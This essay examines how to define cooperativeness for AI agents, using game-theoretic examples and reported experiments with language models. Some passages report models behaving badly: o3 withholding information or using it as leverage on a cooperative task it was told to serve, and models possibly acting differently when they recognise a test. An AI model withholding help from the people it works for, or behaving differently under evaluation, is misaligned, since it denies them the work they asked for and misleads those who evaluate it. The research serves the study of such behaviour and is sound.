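# Defining cooperativeness for AI agents beyond prosocial behaviour

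## The games, the test agents and what a definition is for

In AI research, cooperativeness is a lasting tendency in an agent that makes mutually beneficial outcomes more likely. An agent here is a program that pursues goals with some independence, for example by negotiating a purchase for its owner. Such programs increasingly deal with one another as well as with people, often in mixed-motive interactions, where the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, both want a sale but prefer different prices. Researchers have not settled what the tendency includes. An agent may count as cooperative because it is kind, wastes no mutual gains, splits gains fairly, returns what it receives, keeps to shared norms, or cannot be exploited.

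Since these are different properties, two people can watch the same agent and disagree about whether it is cooperative. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models from seven developers play simple games in which each round offers a choice between cooperating and defecting. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of opening rounds and in more than half of all cases in every round up to the ninth. In the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate, it never cooperated. Affonso ran only one trial per pairing for the strongest models, so the percentages are rough, but the fall from more than half to zero is too large for that to explain. One observer might see a good partner who lapsed at the end, and another a player who behaved well only while defection could be punished.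 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, which may look like loyalty to one observer and an invitation to cheat to another. In both cases the observers agree on what the agent did but disagree about what "cooperative" should mean.

### Two games

Game theory can make such disagreements exact. It describes an interaction by the choices open to each party and by payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for a party by that party's own standards. Payoffs need not be selfish, because if an agent's owner cares about the other side, the agent's payoffs already include that concern.

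The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. One story that fits it has two people who each own a cap that the other would rather have. Each can hand over a cap or keep it, and each does better by keeping it whatever the other does, although both would gain from a swap. With the payoffs that serve here, the agent's own coming first, the game looks like this:

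| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that earns a party the most, given what the other party does. Defection earns 5 instead of 3 against a partner who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner who defects, so it is the best response in either case. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. But it is not Pareto-efficient, because both parties would earn 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no party can do better without another doing worse.

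These are the most common payoffs in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, and Affonso used them too. In repeated play, two players who take turns exploiting each other each average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

Repetition changes the analysis because a partner can respond in the next round to what a player does in this one. If both players know which round is the last, however, the reasoning from the single game still leads them to defect throughout. In a ten-round game, both defect in round ten because no round follows it. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and it requires a known last round. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability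 δ of another, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Always cooperating with this partner earns an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much when δ is one half or more. Players who care only about their own payoffs can therefore sustain cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue.

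*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* explains that repeating a game many times creates many new equilibria, and that in most of them one player earns more than the other. The players are then in conflict over how to divide the gains, in addition to being tempted to defect.

In Bach or Stravinsky the dispute over shares is the whole difficulty. Two friends choose a concert without conferring, and each would rather be at the less favoured concert together than at the favourite alone. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, used an uneven version, in which the first player prefers Bach (B) and the second prefers Stravinsky (S):

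| | Second player goes to B | Second player goes to S |
|---|---|---|
| First player goes to B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player goes to S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so meeting at B and meeting at S are both equilibria. Both are also Pareto-efficient, because switching from B to S lowers the first player's payoff by 2 and raises the second player's by 1. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random with specific probabilities, miss each other more often than they meet, and do worse on average than if they met at either concert. Neither player gains from a missed meeting, so neither is tempted to cause one, but there is also no move that everyone would recognise as the cooperative one. Meeting at B gives the larger total payoff, while meeting at S gives the worse-off player more.

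The uneven payoffs matter because reasonable rules can rank (4,1) and (2,2) differently. If the payoffs from the two meetings were (3,2) and (2,3), the friends could toss a coin and have equal prospects, which would satisfy every impartial rule for ranking the results. Stastny and colleagues had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately, each with its own idea of a reasonable agreement, and let the systems interact only after release.

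An agent's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to its behaviour in Bach or Stravinsky, and vice versa. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which older language models cooperated readily in the first game and coordinated badly in the second. Affonso's newer models coordinated in 62 to 85 per cent of cases across a group of games that included Bach or Stravinsky, while their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Affonso also concludes that models which cooperate more do not demand less when they bargain. The evidence for this is mixed, since Anthropic's models, among the most cooperative, demanded less in one bargaining game than OpenAI's newest. Even so, a definition based only on the prisoner's dilemma would leave out how an agent behaves when there are several good agreements and the parties prefer different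 ones.

### Four test agents

Four simple strategies for repeated play show how definitions of cooperativeness differ. The always-cooperator cooperates in every round and the always-defector defects in every round, whatever their partners do. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. The extortioner cooperates just often enough to keep its partner cooperating and takes an outsized share of whatever the two gain over mutual defection. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested it on human volunteers in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*.

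Some real systems come close to these caricatures. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model in Affonso's sample, was nearly an always-defector. It cooperated 2 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 1 per cent after its partner had defected.

Bach or Stravinsky has no moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect", so the four rules have to be translated. The closest translation treats going to the partner's favourite concert (giving way) as cooperation and going to one's own favourite (insisting) as defection. The always-cooperator then always gives way, and the always-defector always insists. Tit-for-tat gives way once and afterwards does what its partner last did. The extortioner gives way only as often as it must to keep its partner coming to the extortioner's favourite concert. The translation is imperfect because two agents who both give way go to different concerts and earn nothing.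 This is a reason to keep the game, since an account of cooperativeness that works only when moves are labelled will be of little help in a real negotiation.

### Ability and tendency, outcomes and conduct

A capability is what an agent is able to do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the two differed. GPT-4, a model from 2023, played repeated Bach or Stravinsky and chose its own favourite in every round, even though it could predict, when asked, that its partner would alternate between the two options. Coordination improved when the experimenters made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Cooperativeness, as a lasting tendency, is a propensity, but this case shows how hard it is to measure alone, since an agent that fails to cooperate may lack the skill, the inclination or merely a prompt.

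Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, rate cooperativeness on a scale from −3 to +3, where too much is as much a failure as too little. A drone that refuses to synchronise with five others to lift a beam it cannot lift alone scores −3. A secure laboratory's guard who opens the airlock because a compromised colleague demands cooperation scores +3. An agent that joins in when joint work raises expected value and declines when it does not scores 0.

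The idea that an agent can be too cooperative usefully corrects ordinary speech. But the scale also builds in an answer to the question at issue, because each test item states a goal and the correct choice is the one that serves it. In one item, a salesperson must decide whether to split a promising lead with a colleague. The stated goal is the salesperson's own bonus, so keeping the lead is correct. The colleague's gain counts only if the stated goal includes it. The scale therefore measures how far an agent departs from its assignment towards teamwork or isolation, which is not quite the same as a tendency towards mutual benefit. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the scale to measure any AI system, though they did have a second language model rate the machine-written items, and it placed 97 per cent of the cooperativeness items within one level of the intended range.

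Another choice is whether to judge an agent by outcomes, meaning the payoffs the parties end up with, or by conduct, meaning how the agent responds to what has happened so far. Efficiency and fairness are usually matters of outcome, while kindness, reciprocity and norm-following are matters of conduct. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses outcomes. It adapts a well-known definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scores an agent by the mutual gains it achieves in many settings with many partners. Varying the partners is essential because outcomes depend on both parties, and a willing agent paired with a determined defector will achieve little mutual gain. But scoring mutual gains requires first deciding which gains count, and in Bach or Stravinsky both players gain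 from meeting at either concert.

Judging conduct has a different weakness, which is that an observer has to know the game before judging the move, and this is hard outside the laboratory. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, an early attempt to test language models for cooperative tendencies, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) point out that which behaviour is desirable depends on the exact structure of the game. For example, defection is the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once but may not be in one repeated indefinitely. When they asked paid participants and a language model whether written scenarios were prisoner's dilemmas, the judges in the worst case wrongly accepted 85 per cent of the scenarios that were not.

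### Where the question came from

The field of Cooperative AI took shape around *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which describes cooperation as agents seeking ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper emphasises capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. In one of its examples, a driver in heavy traffic would let another car cross the lane if that car could commit to moving on. Dafoe and colleagues wanted a technically precise scope for the field because they feared that "cooperative" would otherwise blur into "trustworthy" or "beneficial". They thought that, for a given situation and set of agents, the problem of improving joint welfare was relatively unambiguous. That holds for the prisoner's dilemma, but in uneven Bach or Stravinsky, two agents can both sincerely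 want to improve joint welfare and still go to different concerts. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that some skills used for cooperation are close to those used for coercion, which is a reason to look at agents' tendencies as well as their skills.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that works to reduce s-risks, the risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. It regards agents that deliberately cause suffering as one of the largest sources of these risks. It counts designing more cooperative AI systems among the most promising remedies, because conflict could break out even between systems that serve their owners faithfully, for example when each has committed itself to terms that the other cannot accept. A definition meant to help prevent rare catastrophes should depend much more on how an agent behaves when bargaining breaks down than on its average score over many harmless games.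 The group also wants systems to keep the motive to avoid such disasters even if their other goals have gone wrong.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, then separated cooperativeness from pure altruism in a call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*. This distinction shapes most later discussion. An agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas can be exploited, and few people would deploy it in most real-world settings. The Foundation therefore looks for propensities that promote mutual benefit even when exploiters are present. It adds that a single propensity, such as punitiveness, can help in one context and cause conflict in another.

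This argument is about which agents are worth building, and it does not show that the always-cooperator is uncooperative in the ordinary sense. Its factual premise also needs qualifying, because companies do release models that cooperate in the last round of a finite game, as Affonso's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. Perhaps this is because few customers choose an assistant by its play in such games. The premise is more plausible when agents handle money against opponents who study them. *Cooperative Agents*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching curriculum, illustrates the premise with a choice between an assistant that always puts the common good first and one that protects its owner's interests, and expects most people and companies to choose the second. The same curriculum calls a formal definition of a cooperative agent "an ongoing area of research".

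Without a definition of cooperativeness, the Cooperative AI Foundation has broken the notion into parts. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which Cecilia Tilli wrote after a workshop in 2025, lists 27 properties in five clusters: basic motives, such as altruism or spite; models of oneself and others; communication and commitment; dealings with norms; and strategic behaviour, which covers the search for Pareto improvements and exploitability. Tilli doesn't claim that any of them is desirable in itself, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people deploy it. She proposes finding out how each property affects the results of interactions and, separately, how far a given agent has it.

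Tilli is also sceptical of running more prisoner's dilemmas with language models. The games are very simple, small changes of wording affect how models play, the training data are full of the same games, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. She adds that a model may cooperate only because it is too poor a strategist to see that it could gain by defecting. That objection has since weakened, because Gemini 3 Pro defected in round ten, as a competent strategist would. All these points are reasons not to predict an agent's behaviour in the world from its play in a small game. They are weaker objections to using small games to test definitions, because a definition that classifies four simple strategies absurdly in a game with four outcomes will still be a bad definition in a richer setting.

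### Three tests for a definition

A definition of cooperativeness is useful if it helps people build, choose or regulate agents. It can fail to do so in three ways, the first of which is classifying the four test agents badly. No sensible definition classifies the always-defector as cooperative, and a definition should not rate tit-for-tat and the extortioner as equally cooperative merely because both sometimes defect. The classification of the always-cooperator is contested, and a definition should include a reason for its choice.

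A definition of cooperativeness may also rest on something that nobody can observe. An observer could not have predicted Gemini 3 Pro's tenth round of play from the previous nine, so a workable definition has to name the situations in which a tendency to cooperate would show, without relying on payoffs that only the parties know.

Finally, a definition may describe an agent that people would refuse to use. Developers who trained their systems to meet it would lose customers to developers who sold agents that bargain harder, so the agents that met in markets and negotiations would be no more cooperative than before.

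## Prosocial behaviour as a definition

In ordinary speech, a cooperative person is a kind one. Under the simplest definition, which follows this usage, an agent is cooperative if it has a lasting tendency towards prosocial behaviour, meaning action that benefits others, whether or not the agent sacrifices anything or anyone reciprocates. To apply this definition to a program, researchers need a way to measure kindness. They have counted cooperative acts, estimated how much weight an agent gives to the other party's payoff, and compared what an agent did with what a self-interested agent would have done in its place.

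### Counting cooperative acts

Counting cooperative moves requires only a record of play and a label for each move. The cooperation rates that Affonso reports for 25 language models are such counts. Their main weakness is that an agent's count depends on its partner. Suppose the extortioner plays so that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times its partner's. It can do this against an always-cooperator by cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives it an average of about 3.7 points a round and its partner about 1.9. Tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round against an always-defector. Anyone who compared these two records would conclude that the extortioner is much more cooperative than tit-for-tat.

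Giving every agent the same partners removes some of the distortion, but Affonso did not do this throughout. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the nine strongest played only the fixed strategies. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent, and the difference in partners may explain part of that gap.

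A count also depends on which acts qualify. Biologists have long used the same words for different things, and West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) tried to settle the vocabulary in *Social semantics*. They define altruism as behaviour that reduces the actor's lifetime reproduction and increases the recipient's. They define cooperation more broadly, as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. The condition about selection excludes accidental benefits. An elephant's dung feeds beetles, but that benefit is not why elephants produce dung, so West and colleagues do not count it as cooperation. They would count it as cooperation if one species of bacterium evolved to produce more waste because a second species fed on it and supplied more of its own waste in return.

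Measuring an agent's gains and losses over its lifetime distinguishes cooperative moves that would count the same in a tally. If game payoffs stand in for offspring, tit-for-tat's opening move is not altruistic when it leads to a long run of mutual cooperation, because the agent gains overall. Cooperating in a known last round is altruistic because the other player has no later chance to reciprocate, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in more than half of cases. The condition about selection is harder to apply to AI. Training is the closest counterpart to natural selection, but an observer who sees only a model's moves cannot tell whether training favoured them because of their effect on others.

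### Weighting the other party's payoff

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent's attitude to its partner with a single number, *a*. The agent maximises its own payoff plus *a* times its partner's payoff. At *a* = 0 it is indifferent to its partner, and at *a* = 1 it cares about both payoffs equally, which Baumann treats as full cooperation. Between these values, it helps its partner when the partner's gain is large enough compared with its own loss. Kindness is part of the agent's goal in this account, so the same value of *a* should predict its behaviour in every game.

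In the prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is at least as good when *a* is 2/3 or more. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so cooperating is at least as good when *a* is 1/4 or more. An agent with *a* = 1/2 therefore defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors.

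This odd result comes from the payoffs. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. An agent that weighs its own loss against its partner's gain therefore has more reason to cooperate with a defector. Not every prisoner's dilemma has this feature. If cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, both thresholds are 1/3. With the payoffs used here, though, two agents with *a* = 1/2 each want to do the opposite of the other. In the stable outcomes, one cooperates and the other defects, and together they earn 5 instead of the 6 available from mutual cooperation.

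Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models Affonso tested, behaved a little like this. It cooperated 14 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22 per cent after its partner had defected. Affonso knew of no strategy in game theory that would explain this pattern. A weight between 1/4 and 2/3 would push an agent towards it, but Llama cooperated so rarely that it may just have played erratically.

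If agents choose each round for its own sake, weights can account for only two of the four test agents:

| Agent | With an always-cooperator | With an always-defector | Weight that gives the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperator | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 2/3 or more |
| Always-defector | Never cooperates | Never cooperates | Below 1/4 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | Cooperates once | None |
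| Extortioner | Cooperates in 7 rounds of 11 | Cooperates hardly ever | None |

No fixed weight can reproduce tit-for-tat, because any weight high enough to make an agent cooperate with cooperators also makes it cooperate with defectors. Baumann therefore lets the weight vary. The agent estimates its partner's weight and adopts roughly the same one, so it reciprocates its partner's kindness.

A self-interested agent that looks ahead may also cooperate, and an observer could mistake its foresight for concern. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) separates foresight from concern in simulations of agents that give some weight to each other's outcomes. Planning further ahead did not measurably change the weight at which pairs reached 80 per cent mutual cooperation. It greatly increased cooperation only when the agents expected their partners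 to return it strongly. When they expected little in return, planning could slightly reduce cooperation. These results suggest that planning further ahead helps agents recognise when cooperation will benefit them but does not make them kinder.

In Bach or Stravinsky, a moderate weight *a* on the other player's payoff can lead both players to prefer the same concert, while an extreme weight can leave them disagreeing. The first player values meeting at Bach at 4 + *a* and meeting at Stravinsky at 2 + 2*a*, so prefers Bach at every weight from 0 to 1. The second values Bach at 1 + 4*a* and Stravinsky at 2 + 2*a*, so prefers Bach only when *a* exceeds 1/2. Two agents who count both payoffs equally therefore prefer Bach, because it has the larger total. Whether the total is the right thing to maximise is a question about welfare functions, the rules that rank outcomes for a group. If the payoffs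 were (3,2) and (2,3), a weight of 1 would leave both players indifferent between the concerts, so kindness would not help them choose.

Pure altruists, who care only about the other's payoff, lie outside Baumann's range. The first player now prefers Stravinsky, because the second earns 2 there instead of 1, and the second prefers Bach, because the first earns 4 there instead of 2. If each generously goes to the other's favourite, they miss each other and both get 0. They could still meet, since neither would want to leave a concert where the other was, but they have the same problem as two selfish friends, with the preferences exchanged. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, two altruists meet 4 times in 9, as often as two selfish players do.

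The weight also depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling all the numbers for the partner's payoffs would not change what the partner preferred, but it would lower the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator from 2/3 to 1/3. The weight is meaningful when both payoffs are sums of money, or when there is some other reason to treat one party's unit as equal to the other's. In a negotiation between a hospital and an insurer, an observer would have to decide how to compare their gains before estimating how much either cared about the other's.

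### Comparing the agent with a self-interested one

Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, object that researchers often judge cooperation by an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach. They measure cooperation by comparing the outcome of an agent's behaviour over a chosen period with the outcome a self-interested agent would have produced in similar circumstances, given the other agents' behaviour. Holding the other agents' behaviour fixed turns the game into a single-agent planning problem that a computer can solve. They applied the measure to several mixed-motive games and to predator-prey simulations.

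A simple version for the prisoner's dilemma credits an agent with the difference between its partner's payoff and what the partner would get from a self-interested agent. If the partner always cooperates, a self-interested agent would defect in every round and leave it with 0. The same partner gets 3 a round from another always-cooperator or from tit-for-tat, about 1.9 from the extortioner and 0 from the always-defector. This ranking is sensible, but the extortioner earns credit only because a self-interested agent would have left such an easily exploited partner with even less.

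The period over which self-interest is judged matters just as much. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a self-interested agent that considers only one round defects, so cooperating earns credit. If the game is likely enough to continue (a probability of 2/3 is enough), a self-interested agent that considers the whole game cooperates, because steady cooperation gives it the highest payoff. Cooperating then earns no credit, and an agent that always defects scores below zero because it makes its partner worse off than self-interest required.

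An observer can score behaviour this way without guessing the agent's motives, but as a definition of cooperativeness, the measure leaves out a great deal. Two self-interested agents who cooperate for a thousand rounds because each expects the other to retaliate against defection would score zero, even though both end up much better off than if they had both defected. The measure captures only kindness beyond what self-interest would motivate, which is narrower than a tendency to make mutually beneficial outcomes more likely.

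### Kind acts as evidence about language models

Researchers can't directly read how much weight a language model gives to others' welfare, so they have to infer it from what the model does. Baumann suggests starting with a range of possible weights and, after each action, giving more credence to the weights that made the action likely. This works only if the observer knows how the agent understands its situation, because an agent that misreads the game can look kinder or more selfish than it is.

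Helping others when it loses nothing by doing so should be the easiest test for an agent to pass, because any positive weight on others' payoffs is enough. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a language model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Messages were free, senders kept a copy of whatever they sent, and a public directory listed who held what. Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and sent everything its partners requested completed 204 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79 per cent of that, OpenAI's o3-mini 50 per cent, and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. Across eight models, all from 2025, general ability was almost unrelated to performance on these tasks.

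A low total could reflect unwillingness or lack of skill, so Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the ideal total, so it knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. When o3 only had to answer requests made by software, it reached 15 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14 per cent even when software answered all its requests, so it clearly lacked skill. In o3's private reasoning, 39 per cent of the entries involved withholding information or using it as leverage, although the task had nothing to bargain over. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning contained none of this. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output. An agent with a weight near zero would behave in much the same way, since it has no reason to help without a reward and even a small reward is enough to make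 it help.

The experiment does not perfectly separate willingness from ability. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered about 95 per cent of the requests it received, yet its total fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the ideal when software made the requests. An unwilling agent should not do worse because its partners ask for more, and the large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse problem, with models giving when it helped nobody. Six players started with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the final total was below 120, there was a known risk that everyone would lose all their remaining units. Reaching the target by equal payments leaves each player with 20, so the group gains from paying only if the risk is above 50 per cent. At a risk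 of 10 per cent, if nobody pays, each player can expect to keep 36. Four of the five models nevertheless paid about 20 at every positive risk. When the risk was zero, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B still paid about 20 units each, and Grok 4.20, from xAI, paid 37. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI, paid nothing.

No weight on others' payoffs can justify paying at zero risk, because the payments make no difference to the other players. These models would score highly on a count of cooperative acts but get no credit in a comparison with self-interest. Some models also failed to respond sensibly to their partners. Playing with five scripted players who never paid, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each gave more than 11 units after the target had become impossible to reach. Qwen3-235B also tended to pay 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth.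 When it replaced one of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games, although six copies of the Gemini model never missed it.

One explanation is the game's arithmetic. The target of 120, divided among six players and ten rounds, is exactly 2 each per round, and the standard prompt hinted twice at an equal split. A model that merely supplies the obvious number will therefore look fair-minded. Deleting the hints did not reduce payments, but a model can easily work out the same number from the target. The standard prompt also said that the group "must" reach the target, but did not specify a goal for the individual player. When Huynh and colleagues wrote in the prompt that only the player's own cash mattered, payments at zero risk fell to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and to about 5 units for Qwen3-235B, while Grok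 4.20 still paid 37. The three models whose payments fell had probably treated reaching the target as their task.

An incompetent agent can also look cooperative, since one that misses the gain from defecting behaves the same way as one that sees it and declines. Asking the agent which choice earns more may not distinguish the two, because its answer may have little to do with how it plays. When questioned separately, three of the models tested by Huynh and colleagues mostly identified the better strategy at each level of risk, yet they paid the same amount at every level.

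A model may also be generous because it recognises a test and has learned that people approve of generosity in tests. For this reason the Cooperative AI Foundation favours tasks that a model cannot easily identify as evaluations. Huynh and colleagues tried a neutral prompt without the game's name or the moral language, and most of the payments at zero risk remained, so the name and moral language were not the main cause. But a game with units, rounds and a pool resembles an experiment however it is worded. Chan and colleagues' early tests included the dictator game, in which one party divides a sum and the other has to accept. This rules out giving in the hope of a return, but it cannot distinguish concern for the other party from a habit of splitting things equally or a wish to please the examiner.

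Comparing a model's behaviour across different tests is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, where cooperating lowered its own payoff, but reached 86 per cent of the ideal total in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, where it only had to answer requests for help and lost nothing by doing so. A small positive weight on others' payoffs would produce that combination. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6 per cent of the time in the games and reached 19 per cent of the ideal total in the experiment, which suggests little concern for others even when helping takes nothing from its own payoff. Together, the two experiments support a claim about a tendency better than either could alone, but their rules differ and they cannot settle the matter.

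A model's tendency to cooperate may not carry over to the next release. In Affonso's tests, cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. The two companies' models thus crossed the human average, about 37 per cent in a single prisoner's dilemma, in opposite directions. These models all faced a similar range of partners, so this comparison is sounder than the one between Anthropic's small and large models. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how companies train their models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, so even one developer's current models can differ widely. A company that tests a purchasing agent for kindness would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the underlying model.

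### Too little and too much

Measures based on counts, weights or comparisons with self-interest run from less kindness to more, without marking a point beyond which kindness becomes a fault. The October 2026 battery by Romero and colleagues places that point at zero on its scale from −3 to +3. The battery covers 28 propensities. It defines cooperativeness as the drive to work jointly towards shared goals, and has separate scales for altruism and competitiveness. An agent can be both highly cooperative and highly competitive, like a good player in a team sport.

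The levels differ in how much an agent will sacrifice. At −1, a programmer rewrites a module that the team already has and delays the project. At −3, the manager of a power grid refuses to pool capacity with a neighbour and lets its own sector fail. At +1, an agent gives up its best computing shift because a partner would like it, and loses 5 per cent of its speed. At +2, an agent co-signs another department's failed audit and brings an investigation on its own department.

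Each question offers one action that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. A rater judges the range of levels at which an agent would answer each question correctly. Researchers can then place an agent at the level that best fits its right and wrong answers. The language models that wrote and rated the cooperativeness questions used the same descriptions of the levels, so their close agreement shows only that the questions are fairly consistent. Researchers do not yet know whether the questions predict how an agent behaves at work.

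The upper half of the scale combines two different faults. In one question, a company's representative can give its trade secrets to another firm, which would prosper while the representative's own company went bankrupt. A partner could exploit this generosity at the owner's expense. In another question, a salesperson can split a promising lead with a colleague, but then both miss their quotas. Nobody gains, as with the payments at zero risk in Huynh and colleagues' game. An agent that makes this second mistake needs better judgement and may not be too kind.

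Another problem with the scale is that its ratings of the test agents depend on the stated goal. If the goal is to maximise the agent's own payoff and the partner always cooperates, the correct choice is to defect in every round. The always-defector then makes no mistakes, while tit-for-tat counts as over-cooperative because it does not exploit a harmless partner. If the goal is instead to maximise the two players' total payoff, both verdicts reverse, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

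## Why unconditional niceness invites exploitation

An agent that cooperates whatever its partner does can score highly on most measures of kindness, but its partner can also exploit it. Exploitation means gaining at another party's expense by relying on that party to keep cooperating, and a partner can always rely on an unconditionally nice agent to do so.

### The partner's best response

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner of an always-cooperator does best by defecting in every round, earning 5 each time while the always-cooperator earns 0. This is true no matter how likely the game is to continue, because an always-cooperator's next move does not depend on its partner's last one. The partner need not be hostile or know what kind of agent it has met. A program that learns by trial and error only has to defect once, receive the higher payoff and have the always-cooperator still cooperate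 in the next round.

A player who always gives way in Bach or Stravinsky loses less. The partner's best response is to insist, so the two always meet at the partner's favourite concert. The player who gives way earns 2 instead of the 4 available at its own favourite if it is the first player, and 1 instead of 2 if it is the second. But giving way is the best response to a partner who insists, because insisting too would earn it nothing.

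### Selection against always-cooperators

A single always-cooperator may happen to meet cooperative partners, but a whole population cannot rely on such luck. Suppose that agents meet at random and that those who earn more become more common, as they would if customers kept switching to the most profitable agent. Let *x* be the share of agents that always cooperate, while the rest always defect. An always-cooperator earns 3 from its own kind and 0 from defectors, an average of 3*x*. An always-defector earns 5 from cooperators and 1 from other defectors, an average of 1 + 4*x*. Defectors therefore earn 1 + *x* more than cooperators whatever the mix, so their share grows.

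In the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, each type grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. Here, in a population of only always-cooperators and always-defectors, the cooperators' share *x* changes at the rate −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*), which is negative whenever both types are present. Selection therefore always ends with defectors alone, as *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) notes.

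The average payoff, 1 + 3*x* − *x*², falls steadily as the share of cooperators, *x*, shrinks, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. When nine agents in ten are always-cooperators, they earn 2.7 each and the defectors earn 4.6, so any owner who can switch to a defector has a reason to do so. Once everybody has switched, everybody earns 1, because the defectors' high payoffs came from exploiting cooperators and none are left.

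### How always-cooperators expose tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat can keep defectors out of a population because it stops cooperating with them after one round. Always-cooperators benefit from this protection without contributing to it. In matches of ten rounds, the strategies earn these totals:

| | Against always-cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
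| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defector | 50 | 14 | 10 |

When there are no defectors, always-cooperators and tit-for-tat players all earn 30 a match. Selection favours neither, so their shares can change by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. Always-cooperators can become common this way without any change in payoffs to show that the population is becoming vulnerable.

Suppose tit-for-tat makes up a share *y* of the population and the rest are always-cooperators. A lone defector who joins them earns 14*y* + 50(1 − *y*), or 50 − 36*y*. This is more than the residents' 30 when *y* is below 20/36, or about 56 per cent. The defector earns 17.6 and dies out if 90 per cent of the residents play tit-for-tat, but earns 35.6 and multiplies if only 40 per cent do.

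Longer matches help because they give tit-for-tat more rounds in which to withhold cooperation. With *n* rounds in a match, the threshold is *n*/(2(*n* − 1)), which is 75 per cent for three rounds and falls towards 50 per cent as matches lengthen, without ever reaching it. A defector can therefore invade once half the players are always-cooperators, however long the matches are.

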